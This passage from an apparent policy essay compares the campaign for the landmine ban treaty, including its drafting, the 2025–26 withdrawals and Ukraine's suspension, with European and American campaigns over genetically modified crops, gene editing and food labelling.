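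Williams had reason to praise a structure she had helped design, and the campaign's success does not prove that an office would have harmed it. But the arrangement fits what Levi and Murphy found about the Seattle coalitions. The landmine campaign had few staff of its own, but its members made specific commitments to each other and met often enough to notice who had kept them.

Every member of the landmine campaign wanted the same ban, so members could accurately cite one another's support for it. They also avoided the kind of embarrassment that Friends of the Earth later suffered in the cloning dispute.

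### The Ottawa Process

A 1980 convention on conventional weapons already set some rules on landmines. Governments met in Vienna in 1995 to strengthen these rules but failed to agree. In May 1996, in Geneva, they settled on modest changes, such as requiring mines scattered from a distance to be detectable and to destroy themselves. The conference worked by consensus, so any country could hold up an agreement, and even these changes had to wait until Pakistan backed down.

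That spring the campaign had invited governments that favoured a ban to meet separately. Some campaigners worried that the governments would take over and weaken the demand. At the end of the Geneva conference Canada offered to host a larger meeting, and in October 1996 these governments came to Ottawa, expecting to draw up a plan. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, challenged them to negotiate a complete ban within a year. According to Williams, even the governments that truly wanted a ban were horrified. But they had just publicly declared their support for one, and they found it hard to explain why they could not start negotiating.

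Clinton preferred to negotiate at the UN's Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included Russia and China but worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision. Human Rights Watch complained in 1997 that after six months the conference had not even agreed to put landmines on its agenda. The Canadian route, which became known as the Ottawa Process, was open to any government that accepted the aim of a ban, and governments that did not accept it could not stop the others.

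The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 with five demands, presented as a single package. It wanted an exception for Korea, a later starting date, a different definition of an antipersonnel mine, stricter verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The Pentagon argued that only mines could slow a North Korean invasion long enough for reinforcements to arrive. Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* explained that Seoul lies only 27 miles from the border and that the North had a million soldiers on the other side. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that mines would not stop these troops but would delay them until other weapons could be used. The change in definition would have exempted American systems that combine antitank mines with antipersonnel mines that protect them.

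The other governments refused, and 89 countries approved the treaty without the American exceptions. Williams believed this was the first time smaller powers had resisted heavy pressure from a superpower to weaken such a treaty, and noted that the final text was stronger than the draft. Clinton declined to sign. He ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to the mines for use outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*, a military news report. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa.

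The campaign was as strict about mines as the opponents of research cloning later were about embryos, but its strictness did not prevent a treaty, because it had found a way to proceed without the governments that objected. The drawback was that the treaty did not bind those governments.

### The Nobel Prize and a quarrel

In October 1997, while governments were preparing to sign the treaty, the Norwegian Nobel Committee split the Peace Prize equally between the campaign and Williams, its coordinator. This was an awkward way to reward a movement that had tried to belong equally to all its members. The committee did not name Muller, who had given Williams the job and whose foundation had helped start the campaign.

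Muller and Williams fell out after the prize, but their quarrel did no obvious damage to the campaign's work. The treaty came into force on 1 March 1999, and hundreds of organisations joined the campaign in the two years after the prize. The lack of a head office probably helped, because the national campaigns had their own staff, money and contacts with ministers and could carry on without choosing between the two leaders.

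At least three of the six founders are still active in the cause. The Mines Advisory Group still clears mines and campaigns for the ban. Human Rights Watch and Handicap International (now called Humanity & Inclusion) lead the research for the campaign's annual report, Landmine Monitor. The report gives members a regular task now that they have won their treaty, and governments have a reason to read it because the treaty's verification is weak.

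### What the treaty requires

A member must never use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. It must destroy its stocks within four years of joining and clear its minefields within ten, although it can ask for more time to clear them. Countries that can afford to should help with clearance and with the care of victims. The treaty permits anti-vehicle mines and also permits devices that a soldier sets off by remote control. Governments cannot join with reservations, so none can exempt a particular border or kind of mine.

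Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but clearing mines from the ground has been slower. In 2024 organisations around the world cleared about 175 square kilometres and destroyed 131,190 antipersonnel mines, according to the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) summary *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025). Almost 93% of that land was in member countries, and Oman became the 33rd member to declare itself free of mines. Croatia announced in February 2026 that it had cleared its last known minefield, 31 years after its war ended, according to ReliefWeb. MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) gives a much larger figure of 1,114 square kilometres for 2024, but this is land that members "released", which includes areas where surveyors found nothing to clear.

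The treaty also influenced some countries that had refused to join. The United States stopped producing antipersonnel mines, used them only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* (Leklem, 1998) describes a 1998 letter in which the Clinton administration promised to sign by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives to the mines.

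MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. That is still far below the 25,000 a year that Clinton mentioned in 1996, but the older number was an estimate and the new one counts only recorded casualties, so the size of the fall is uncertain. About 84% of the victims in 2025 were civilians. In Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, the mines killed or wounded about five people a day. In Syria, which like Myanmar does not belong to the treaty, casualties rose by more than half as people returned home after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government.

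### Five exits

Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended in March 2025 that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five countries sent formal notice between 27 June and 20 August. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

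A government can leave the treaty fairly easily in peacetime. It gives notice with its reasons, and its withdrawal takes effect six months later without any other member's consent. But if the country is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The drafters did not want governments to give up the ban when they were most tempted to use mines.

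Unfortunately, the clause also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, because it cannot legally leave once the invasion has begun. The five governments left this way. Ukraine stayed in the treaty, and by 2025 it could no longer legally leave.

The governments' main argument was that Russia had invaded a neighbour and had not accepted the ban. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively, and that Russia and Ukraine have used at least 13 types between them since February 2022. The military case for mines is strongest for a country with a long border and a small army, because mines slow attackers and steer them towards places where the defenders can concentrate their fire, so fewer soldiers are needed. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, said that one reason for Finland's leaving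 was what Ukrainians had told his colleagues about different mines and their effects.

The treaty's supporters answered that mines would hurt the countries that laid them. In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, pointed out that clearing the land afterwards could take decades and enormous resources. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took the same view in *These weapons belong in the past* (2026). At the members' annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations said mines had no military value that could justify the harm, while others said they understood the departing countries' fears. The final report expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

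The humanitarian reply is well supported on harm to civilians, since mines remain dangerous for decades. It is less convincing to a government that expects an occupation to kill more of its people than its own minefields would. The campaign compares having minefields with being at peace without them, while the Baltic governments compare it with being overrun by Russia. To persuade those governments, the campaign would have to show that mines do little to stop an attack or that other weapons can do the same job. It has argued both since the 1990s, but the fighting in Ukraine has made the first argument harder to win.

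Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributed the casualties of 2025 partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five departures are very unlikely to have contributed, because the first took effect only that December. Their effect on casualties will depend on whether there is a war and, if so, how well the armies record and clear their mines.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw from the treaty. Because it was at war, its withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended, so in July it told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Ukraine was already breaking the ban: researchers had reported new use of mines by its forces since 2022. In November 2024 the United States approved sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines, despite its own policy against such transfers. Lloyd Austin, then the defence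 secretary, said the Ukrainians needed things that could slow the Russians down (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

The treaty has no clause on suspension. At a meeting in December 2025 that Ukraine did not attend, the other members stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to stay engaged. They were probably right about the law. If any country could suspend the ban once it was at war, the ban would apply mainly in peacetime, when it is least needed, and the treaty's limit on wartime withdrawal would be pointless. But the members had no way to make Ukraine comply, and few wanted to punish a country that was defending itself. Ukraine therefore formally remains a member while its army uses the mines the treaty bans.

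### A million Finnish mines

Finland had joined the treaty late. It gave up its antipersonnel mines in 2012 and destroyed its remaining stock, most of which the military had built to a 1960s design. In October 2026 its armed forces said they wanted to buy a million new mines from Finnish manufacturers. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a report from the news agency STT, puts the planned cost at about €100 million, or €100 a mine, and the start of production at 2028. According to its headline, the million mines are only a beginning.

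The army wants two kinds of mine. One is attached to something above the ground, such as a tree, and connected to a tripwire. The other lies on or under the ground and goes off when somebody steps on it. The army has not signed a contract and is still asking companies whether they are interested. Mikkonen thinks about half a dozen could make the mines, including shell manufacturers and ordinary machine shops.

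Finland is turning to its own industry partly because few other countries can supply it. Most of its partners still belong to the treaty and may not make or sell these mines, and only a few of its usual arms suppliers, such as the United States, South Korea and Israel, have stayed outside. The ban therefore still slows rearmament for a country that has left it, as any rule that closes down an industry does. That effect will weaken as production restarts. Poland and Lithuania also plan to make mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland together intend to produce millions. Mikkonen suggested that the Baltic states and Poland might be interested in Finnish mines. Once these factories exist, their owners and workers will have a reason to oppose a return to the treaty, a case of the commercial interests in Yandle's theory working against a restriction.

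Mikkonen promised, on the risk to civilians, that the army will not lay live mines in peacetime, and that after a war it will know where its mines are and be able to clear them. The first promise is easy to keep, but the second depends on records surviving the war and on Finland controlling the land when it ends. Most of Finland's mine accidents happened in Lapland after the Second World War. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, Overton (2026) objected to the purchase because of the risk to civilians, and several human rights organisations had opposed Finland leaving the treaty for the same reason.

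### American policy since 1997

The United States never carried out its conditional promise to sign by 2006. In June 2014 President Obama announced that the country would stop producing or buying antipersonnel mines, and his administration ruled out using them outside Korea. The first Trump administration reversed Obama's policy in January 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. President Biden restored most of it in 2022, then approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

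In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replaced Biden's landmine policy with interim rules (Department of War, 2025). The rules no longer limit mine use to Korea, and they let regional commanders approve it in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances. They still forbid mines that stay dangerous indefinitely. Every mine must be able to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that makes it harmless if this fails. Hegseth asked officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. The interim rules apply until the secretary signs one.

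American landmine policy has changed direction with every president since Obama. A treaty would have been harder to reverse, although Finland and Poland show that states can leave one. American funding for clearance has also become less reliable. The United States was still the largest donor in 2024, but it gave over a third less than in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

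### Did the absence of the great powers make the exits likely?

The countries that refused to sign in 1997 mostly cited security. Russia wanted mines to protect its borders and nuclear plants, China to prevent foreign military interference, India and Pakistan to defend themselves, and the United States to defend South Korea. On the day the campaign won the Nobel Prize, President Yeltsin announced that Russia would sign, as Time's *Nobel Boost for Land Mine Ban* reported, but it never did. Russia's neighbours that joined the treaty therefore gave up a weapon that Russia kept. Of the six NATO countries that have a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the treaty.

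Russia never joined the treaty, so its absence alone does not explain why other states left. Poland signed in 1997, and Finland joined in 2012 knowing that Russia had not. Both stayed until three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's refusal to join had made the treaty vulnerable, and the invasion turned that weakness into a reason to leave. But states facing serious threats do not always reject the treaty. Norway, which hosted the final negotiations, has stayed, and Lebanon joined in 2026 despite its recent wars. Lebanon's entry brought membership to 162, only four fewer than before the exits.

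China's absence seems to have mattered less, because the five governments that left were not worried about a Chinese invasion. American membership might have helped, since it would have stopped the United States from supplying mines to Ukraine, or at least made doing so illegal, and would have let Washington press its allies to stay. But Russia's neighbours would still have faced a country that kept its mines. If the treaty had also included the right to leave in a national emergency, as the United States demanded, Ukraine could have withdrawn legally during the war.

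If the negotiators of 1997 had waited for Russia and China, there would probably have been no treaty, judging by the Conference on Disarmament. The countries that joined would then have kept millions of mines that they have since destroyed, and many would have had less reason to clear their land. The negotiators therefore seem to have been right to go ahead without Russia and China, even though the treaty was always likely to fail first on Russia's border. An AI agreement that a leading power refused to join would have the same weakness.

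Leaving a treaty is also easier than repealing a national law. Supporters of embryo editing must persuade both chambers of Congress to drop Aderholt's rider, but the Finnish government needed only its own parliament's approval to leave the landmine treaty. The campaign's 1,000 or more members had no vote there, and most of them worked in countries that Russia does not threaten.

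## Why did opponents of genetically modified crops win lasting rules in Europe and split in the United States?

The European Union's (EU) strict rules on genetically modified crops have lasted for more than 20 years, partly because a member that dislikes a common food law has to persuade most of the other members to change it, whereas a government can leave the landmine treaty on six months' notice. In June 2026, however, the EU exempted most gene-edited plants from those rules, and several old opponents of modified crops supported the exemption.

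American opponents wanted labels on food, a much smaller demand than the Europeans', and they split in 2016 when Congress offered a weak labelling law. The two campaigns used many of the same arguments, but the Europeans organised before their farmers had planted much genetically modified seed, under a law that kept each modified crop off the market until officials approved it. By the time Californians voted on labels in 2012, about nine-tenths of American maize and soya was genetically modified, and companies could sell the food without labelling it.

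### Farmers, shoppers and a prince

Genetically modified soya beans from the United States began to reach European ports in 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying beef was safe. Many Europeans therefore had little faith in similar assurances about soya.

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth feared that modified plants would pass their genes to wild relatives and encourage farmers to spray more weedkiller. Consumer organisations mostly wanted labels. Small farmers did not want to depend on a few companies for patented seed, and in France some of them, led by the sheep farmer José Bové, destroyed modified plants. Organic growers, whose rules forbid modified seed, could lose sales if a neighbour's pollen reached their fields.

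Conservatives with rural voters wanted to protect family farms and regional food. Prince Charles wrote in 1998 that genetic modification took mankind into "realms that belong to God". In 2009 a German minister from Bavaria's Christian Social Union banned the only genetically modified maize grown in the country, and in 2011 Viktor Orbán's government wrote a commitment to farming without genetically modified organisms into Hungary's constitution. *How Italy's agri-business softened the country's opposition to GMOs* (Galindo and Prtorić, 2025) reports that thousands of Italian municipalities declared themselves free of modified crops. Coldiretti, Italy's largest farming union, sided with small farmers who often distrusted it.

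Supermarkets joined for commercial reasons. The British chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the following year Sainsbury's, Carrefour, Marks & Spencer and several others formed a group to find suppliers of unmodified ingredients. Most of the modifications helped farmers control weeds or insects, so shoppers lost nothing by avoiding them. A cheap tomato paste, clearly labelled as modified, was an exception, and it sold well in British shops until the controversy grew. Supermarkets didn't profit from a ban, so they were not quite the bootleggers of Yandle's theory. They wanted to avoid upsetting customers, and they had no reason to stay in the alliance if customers stopped caring. But while they stayed, they could remove the market for a crop even where the law allowed it.

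### Five governments stop the approvals

A 1990 European law required authorisation to sell or plant a modified crop. If any government objected to an application, the others had to approve it by a qualified majority, which gave larger countries more votes. The last approvals under this system came in October 1998.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals of modified crops until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified ingredients. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes, four more than they needed to block a decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still have approved crops when governments failed to agree, but it didn't. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the halt was never formally adopted and resulted from action or inaction by the five governments, the Commission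 or both.

American opponents of cloning needed 60 senators to pass even a temporary ban. The five European governments needed no new law, because they could impose their moratorium by withholding permission. They had also set a condition for lifting it that others could meet. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a modified sweet maize after the new rules had taken effect.

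### Labels and paper trails

The EU had meanwhile tightened its approval procedure. According to the European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation*, a 2001 directive requires companies to submit each genetically modified organism (GMO) to a risk assessment and to renew any authorisation after at most ten years. But the law extends an authorisation automatically while officials consider renewing it, so MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that was then the only modified crop Europeans could grow, stayed legal after its ten years.

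Two regulations followed in 2003. One requires a label on food made from modified crops, even refined oil with no detectable altered DNA. It exempts accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. Because no test can show whether oil or sugar came from a modified crop, the other regulation requires every business in the supply chain to tell the next one in writing when a product comes from one, and to keep the records for five years.

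Without the European rules, shoppers who wanted to avoid modified food would have had to investigate it, and companies that wanted to avoid it would have had to pay for separate supplies and tests. The rules instead require companies that use modified crops to do the paperwork and print the label, and most food manufacturers preferred to change their recipes.

The labelling law doesn't cover meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate modified feed. European livestock farmers import tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it modified, so a label on their products would have made them powerful opponents of the law. The exemption probably did much to make the rules last. It also let campaigners describe Europe as nearly free of modified food, even though its pigs and chickens ate large amounts of modified feed.

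### A defeat at the World Trade Organization

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that the moratorium was illegal. American maize growers were reportedly losing about $300 million a year in exports. The three countries dated the moratorium from October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, but the panel found one only from June 1999. The WTO's summary, reproduced as the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006*, says that it ran until August 2003, but that is when the WTO set up the panel, not necessarily when the moratorium ended.

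The WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in 24 of 27 pending applications, according to USTR, the American government's trade office. It also ruled against bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. But the panel did not examine whether modified products were safe, as GMWatch's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* noted.

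The EU did not appeal, and very little changed. The halt had ended two years earlier, and the case did not concern the labelling laws. National bans survived too. The Commission repeatedly asked governments to make Austria and Hungary lift theirs, but 22 of the 27 member states voted in March 2009 to let them stay. The bans had a weak legal basis, since EU law allowed them only when new information pointed to a risk. According to a presentation on a Hungarian government website, the EU's food safety authority had not confirmed any of them.

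### Nineteen countries opt out

The European Commission eventually stopped trying to make reluctant countries grow the crops. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave them two ways to refuse. While the EU is considering a crop, a government can ask for its territory to be left out of the authorisation, and the exclusion takes effect unless the company objects within 30 days. After the EU authorises a crop, a government can still ban it on grounds such as land use, farm policy or the cost of keeping modified and ordinary crops apart.

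For six months in 2015, governments could also use the first method for MON 810. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) records that nineteen did. Seventeen excluded their whole territory, while Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and Britain only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. Ireland did not opt out because nobody was going to grow the maize there, and Romania's agriculture minister saw no reason to exclude a crop that the Commission considered safe, according to NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs*.

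Under the first method, a government did not have to give a reason. This is the closest any of these campaigns came to the kind of agreement Sunstein recommended. Hungary could refuse the maize to defend national tradition, and Scotland could refuse it to protect the image of its food and drink. Neither had to prove the maize was dangerous, which they had failed to do when they relied on emergency bans. Countries that wanted the maize, chiefly Spain, could keep growing it.

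Monsanto, which sold MON 810, did not object to any of the exclusions. It had announced in 2013 that it was withdrawing its applications to grow new crops in Europe, so it had little left to defend. An Italian farmer who had planted the maize despite the ban challenged the procedure and lost in February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026), a government has to justify a ban only if the company opposes it, and Monsanto had not. The judges also noted that Italians could still import and buy products containing the maize.

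### The gene-editing law of 2026

Most modified crops of the 1990s were transgenic, meaning scientists had given them genes from an unrelated species, often a bacterium. With newer tools such as Crispr, breeders can instead change a plant's existing genes or add one from a close relative. The EU calls these methods new genomic techniques (NGTs). In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that the resulting plants were GMOs and had to meet the same rules as transgenic crops.

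The European Commission proposed in 2023 to exempt many gene-edited plants from the old rules, and the exemption became law on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Officials are still writing the detailed requirements.

The law divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding might also have produced. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, puts the limit at 40 changes for soya, 80 for potatoes and 120 for wheat. Il Sole 24 Ore's *New biotechnologies* gives 20, which may be the limit for each set of chromosomes, since potatoes have four sets and wheat has six. Companies will not have to submit category 1 plants to a risk assessment, give regulators a method for detecting them or label the food,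 although seed bags must be labelled. Member states will not be able to ban them. Category 2 contains the other gene-edited plants, which stay under rules much like those for older GMOs. Those rules also apply to any plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide, the two traits that Europeans had mostly been fighting since the 1990s.

The procedure in the European Parliament helped the law's supporters. In 2024 Parliament had asked for labels and a ban on patenting the plants, but governments rejected both. When the text came back in June 2026, it would pass unless more than half of all 720 members voted to reject or amend it, and only 663 were present. Meunier, who opposed the law, reports that some amendments failed by very narrow margins. For decades, opponents of modified crops had benefited from rules that kept a crop out unless enough people agreed to let it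 in, but this time the opponents needed the large majority.

### Former allies on both sides

All five governments that had halted approvals in 1999 supported the law when ministers voted in April 2026. The Council of the European Union's record lists six countries against (Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) and three abstaining (Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany). Of the 18 countries that had opted out of MON 810 maize in 2015 and were still in the EU, 11 voted for the law and four against. The other two opponents, Romania and Slovakia, had never opted out and were among the few countries where farmers had grown the maize.

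Coldiretti's change of side was probably the most important in Italy. Galindo and Prtorić trace it to a campaign by an association of Italian plant geneticists, which wanted to avoid the mistakes the industry had made with the first modified crops. The association hired a science journalist, who proposed calling the methods "assisted evolution techniques". The association and Coldiretti presented the idea in a farming magazine in September 2021, with Bayer's Italian branch as a sponsor. Drought made farmers more interested in the methods. In 2024 scientists planted an edited rice in an Italian field, the first such trial in nearly two decades, but activists destroyed it.

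Coldiretti denies that it has changed its principles. Luigi Scordamaglia, its head of international policy, told Il Sole 24 Ore that older genetically modified crops contain genes from distant species and encourage farmers to use weedkillers, while gene-edited crops do neither. He compared gene editing to a scalpel and the older method to a hatchet. The nationalist Patriots group in the European Parliament similarly said its members "remain opposed" to GMOs but consider new genomic techniques entirely different. The distinction has some scientific basis, since many edits could also arise by natural mutation. It also let politicians and farm leaders support the new crops without admitting they had been wrong about the old ones.

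Organic farmers had no such option, because their own rules still exclude all modified plants. FederBio, the Italian association of organic producers, argued that its members could not guarantee food free of gene-edited ingredients if nobody had to declare those ingredients. In Navdanya International's *GMO deregulation becomes law in Europe* (2026), 20 Italian organisations representing small farmers, organic farmers and others protested that the big farming associations had acted against farmers' interests. Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, had called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

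Supermarkets divided less than farmers did, but many now asked only for labels. In a letter, 376 companies, including the chains REWE, Spar Austria and Biocoop, called for "freedom of choice", TVC News reported. Consumer groups took a similar position. SAFE (2026), a European food-safety group, said it was "not opposed to NGTs as such" but wanted shoppers to know what they were buying. Germany's main farmers' association and its organic food association disagree about gene editing but campaigned together for an amendment to limit patents, according to Ohne Gentechnik's *Continued resistance to EU deregulation of new genetic engineering*. Small breeders and large farms can both dislike paying for patented genes, whatever they think of the technique.

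Two lawsuits now challenge the law. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has sued in the Court of Justice, and that a German organic breeding association and others have sued in the EU's General Court. Robert Fico, Slovakia's prime minister, said he worried that modified food might harm people's health and called the law "only about business", according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). His government was already suing the EU over its plan to stop importing Russian gas, so the case also fits a wider quarrel with Brussels. The breeders rely more on their property rights and freedom to do business. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, admits in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* that private parties may have trouble getting the court to hear them. Slovakia does not have that problem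 because it is a member state.

Opponents have had more success in Britain. The government loosened the rules for gene-edited crops in England after Britain left the EU, but in June 2026 the High Court ruled that it had acted irrationally and unlawfully when it removed mandatory labelling and traceability, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*.

### California votes on labels

American regulators decided in 1992 that food from modified crops needed no special approval or label if it was otherwise like ordinary food. Farmers planted the crops quickly from 1996, so the rural conservatives who might have joined a European-style alliance mostly represented people who grew them. The American campaign depended instead on environmentalists, consumer groups, alternative-health businesses and organic companies. These groups campaigned for labels because the idea was so popular. In a 2013 New York Times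 poll, 93% of Americans said food with modified ingredients should be labeled.

Proposition 37, on the November 2012 ballot in California, the most populous state, would have required these labels. Its supporters spent about $9 million. Their largest contributors included the campaign group Organic Consumers Association and a company owned by Joseph Mercola, who sold food supplements online. Opponents spent about $46 million, including $8 million from Monsanto. Some of this money came from companies that owned organic brands. General Mills, for instance, owned the organic brand Cascadian Farm but sold far more food with genetically modified ingredients.

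In September the measure led by 61% to 25% in a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times. Opponents then ran weeks of advertisements predicting higher grocery bills and mocking exemptions such as the one for restaurant food, and the lead shrank to two points. The measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. Similar measures lost by about two points in Washington state in 2013 and by only 837 votes out of 1.5 million in Oregon in 2014.

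Vermont's legislature succeeded where the ballot campaigns had failed. Connecticut and Maine had passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough neighbouring states joined them, but the law Vermont passed in 2014 had no such condition and came into force on 1 July 2016. Printing separate packets for such a small state was impractical, and in the months before the deadline General Mills, Mars and Kellogg announced that they would label their products across the country. For the first time in the American campaign, labelling would go ahead unless its opponents acted to stop it.

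### The organic industry accepts a compromise

The food industry wanted Congress to override Vermont's labeling law, as AI companies would later ask it to override state laws on AI. The House passed a bill in July 2015 that would have replaced state labels with a voluntary scheme, but a similar bill got only 48 votes in the Senate the following March. The Senate bill's sponsor, the Kansas Republican Pat Roberts, then negotiated with Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat who was close to organic producers. Their bill required disclosure but let companies choose between text on the package, a symbol and a digital code that shoppers had to scan with a phone.

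The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses from small farms to multinational companies, supported the federal bill. It pointed out that Vermont's law protected shoppers in only one state and exempted many products containing meat, such as soups and ready meals, that the federal law would cover. The bill also let companies label any certified organic product "non-GMO" without further proof. This was valuable to them, though many of their customers already knew that the organic seal excluded modified ingredients. Gary Hirshberg, chairman of the organic yogurt company Stonyfield and of the campaign Just Label It, welcomed a mandatory national system and the protection for organic labels, but was disappointed that shoppers would need smartphones to get the information.

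The Organic Consumers Association and the Center for Food Safety thought the bill was worse than nothing. Andrew Kimbrell, who had also been one of the pro-choice opponents of cloning, led the Center. The two groups argued that the bill would replace a real label in Vermont with a code that hardly anyone would scan, that poor, old and rural shoppers were the least likely to have a smartphone to scan it with, and that the bill set no fines for companies that disobeyed. They also objected to the definition of a bioengineered food as one that "contains" modified genetic material. The Food and Drug Administration warned that this definition might exclude oil from modified soya, because refining removes the DNA.

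On 6 July, protesters from the Organic Consumers Association threw about $2,000 in banknotes from the gallery onto the Senate floor. The Senate passed the bill 63 to 30 the next day, with Bernie Sanders of Vermont voting against it. President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. The soap company Dr. Bronner's, a major funder of the labelling campaigns, left the Organic Trade Association in protest, as did an association of organic seed growers.

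The organic companies and the campaign groups each had a reasonable case, but they were protecting different things. An organic company can sell its products under any labelling law, or none, as long as shoppers trust the organic seal. If ordinary food carries no useful label, shoppers worried about genetically modified ingredients have more reason to look for that seal. But a campaign group that had promised its members clear labels got little to show them from the 2016 bill. The companies could therefore accept a deal that would have embarrassed the campaigners, and the companies' support made it easier for Democrats to vote for a bill that overrode a state law.

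It is less clear that the split decided the outcome. Roberts needed 12 more votes than he had received in March, and compulsory disclosure might have won them even without the trade association's support. But the campaign groups had relied heavily on organic businesses for money and respectability, and members of Congress could now point to organic businesses that wanted the bill.

### The courts and the word "bioengineered"

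The Agriculture Department wrote the detailed rules in 2018, and they became compulsory in 2022. As campaigners had feared, the rules excluded refined oils and sugars if tests could not detect modified genetic material. Companies also had to describe their products as "bioengineered", a word that many shoppers had never seen on food.

The campaigners and some of their commercial allies sued together in 2020 over the USDA's disclosure rules. The plaintiffs included the Center for Food Safety and the grocery chain Natural Grocers, according to Must Read Alaska's *Federal Appeals Court Overturns USDA's GMO Labeling Loophole for Ultra-Processed Foods*. In 2022, a district court upheld most of the rules but found fault with the option of disclosure by text message. Both sides appealed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure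 Rule*.

On 31 October 2025 the federal appeals court in San Francisco gave the campaigners most of what they wanted. Covington expects that many more products could now need a label, according to its *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025). The judges reasoned that a food may contain modified material even when none is detected, according to the University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*. They also told the district court to cancel the rules on digital codes and text messages. But they let the Department of Agriculture keep the word "bioengineered", as Law360 reports in *Natural Grocers, et al v. Brooke Rollins, et al* (2025).

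After the ruling, the old labeling rules apply until the district court issues its orders and the department writes new rules, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). Opponents of the 2016 compromise may still get better labels from the law they tried to stop, since the ruling was based on that law. If the department covers oils and sugars and requires a visible notice, all 50 states will have rules fairly close to the ones Vermont had for a month.

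### Catholics and Golden Rice

Religious groups have disagreed about modified crops more openly than about editing babies, and views have ranged widely even within the Catholic Church. In 2009 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists that advises the Vatican, hosted a week of discussions on modified crops for poor countries. The participants concluded that genetic modification was not dangerous in itself and that excessive regulation was keeping useful crops from the poor, but the Academy's chancellor later stressed that this was not its official position. Cardinal Peter Turkson, who led the Vatican's council for justice and peace, worried that African farmers would have to buy seed from foreign companies. In *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis wrote that there was "no conclusive proof" that modified cereals harmed people, but warned that the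 spread of these crops had left land with fewer owners.

Ingo Potrykus, a member of the Academy and a co-inventor of Golden Rice, organised the 2009 meeting. Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. The developers estimated that the rice could supply 30% to 50% of a young child's average requirement. They also promised that poor farmers could save and replant the seed without paying royalties, so the usual complaint about patents and corporate seed is much weaker against Golden Rice than against Monsanto's maize.

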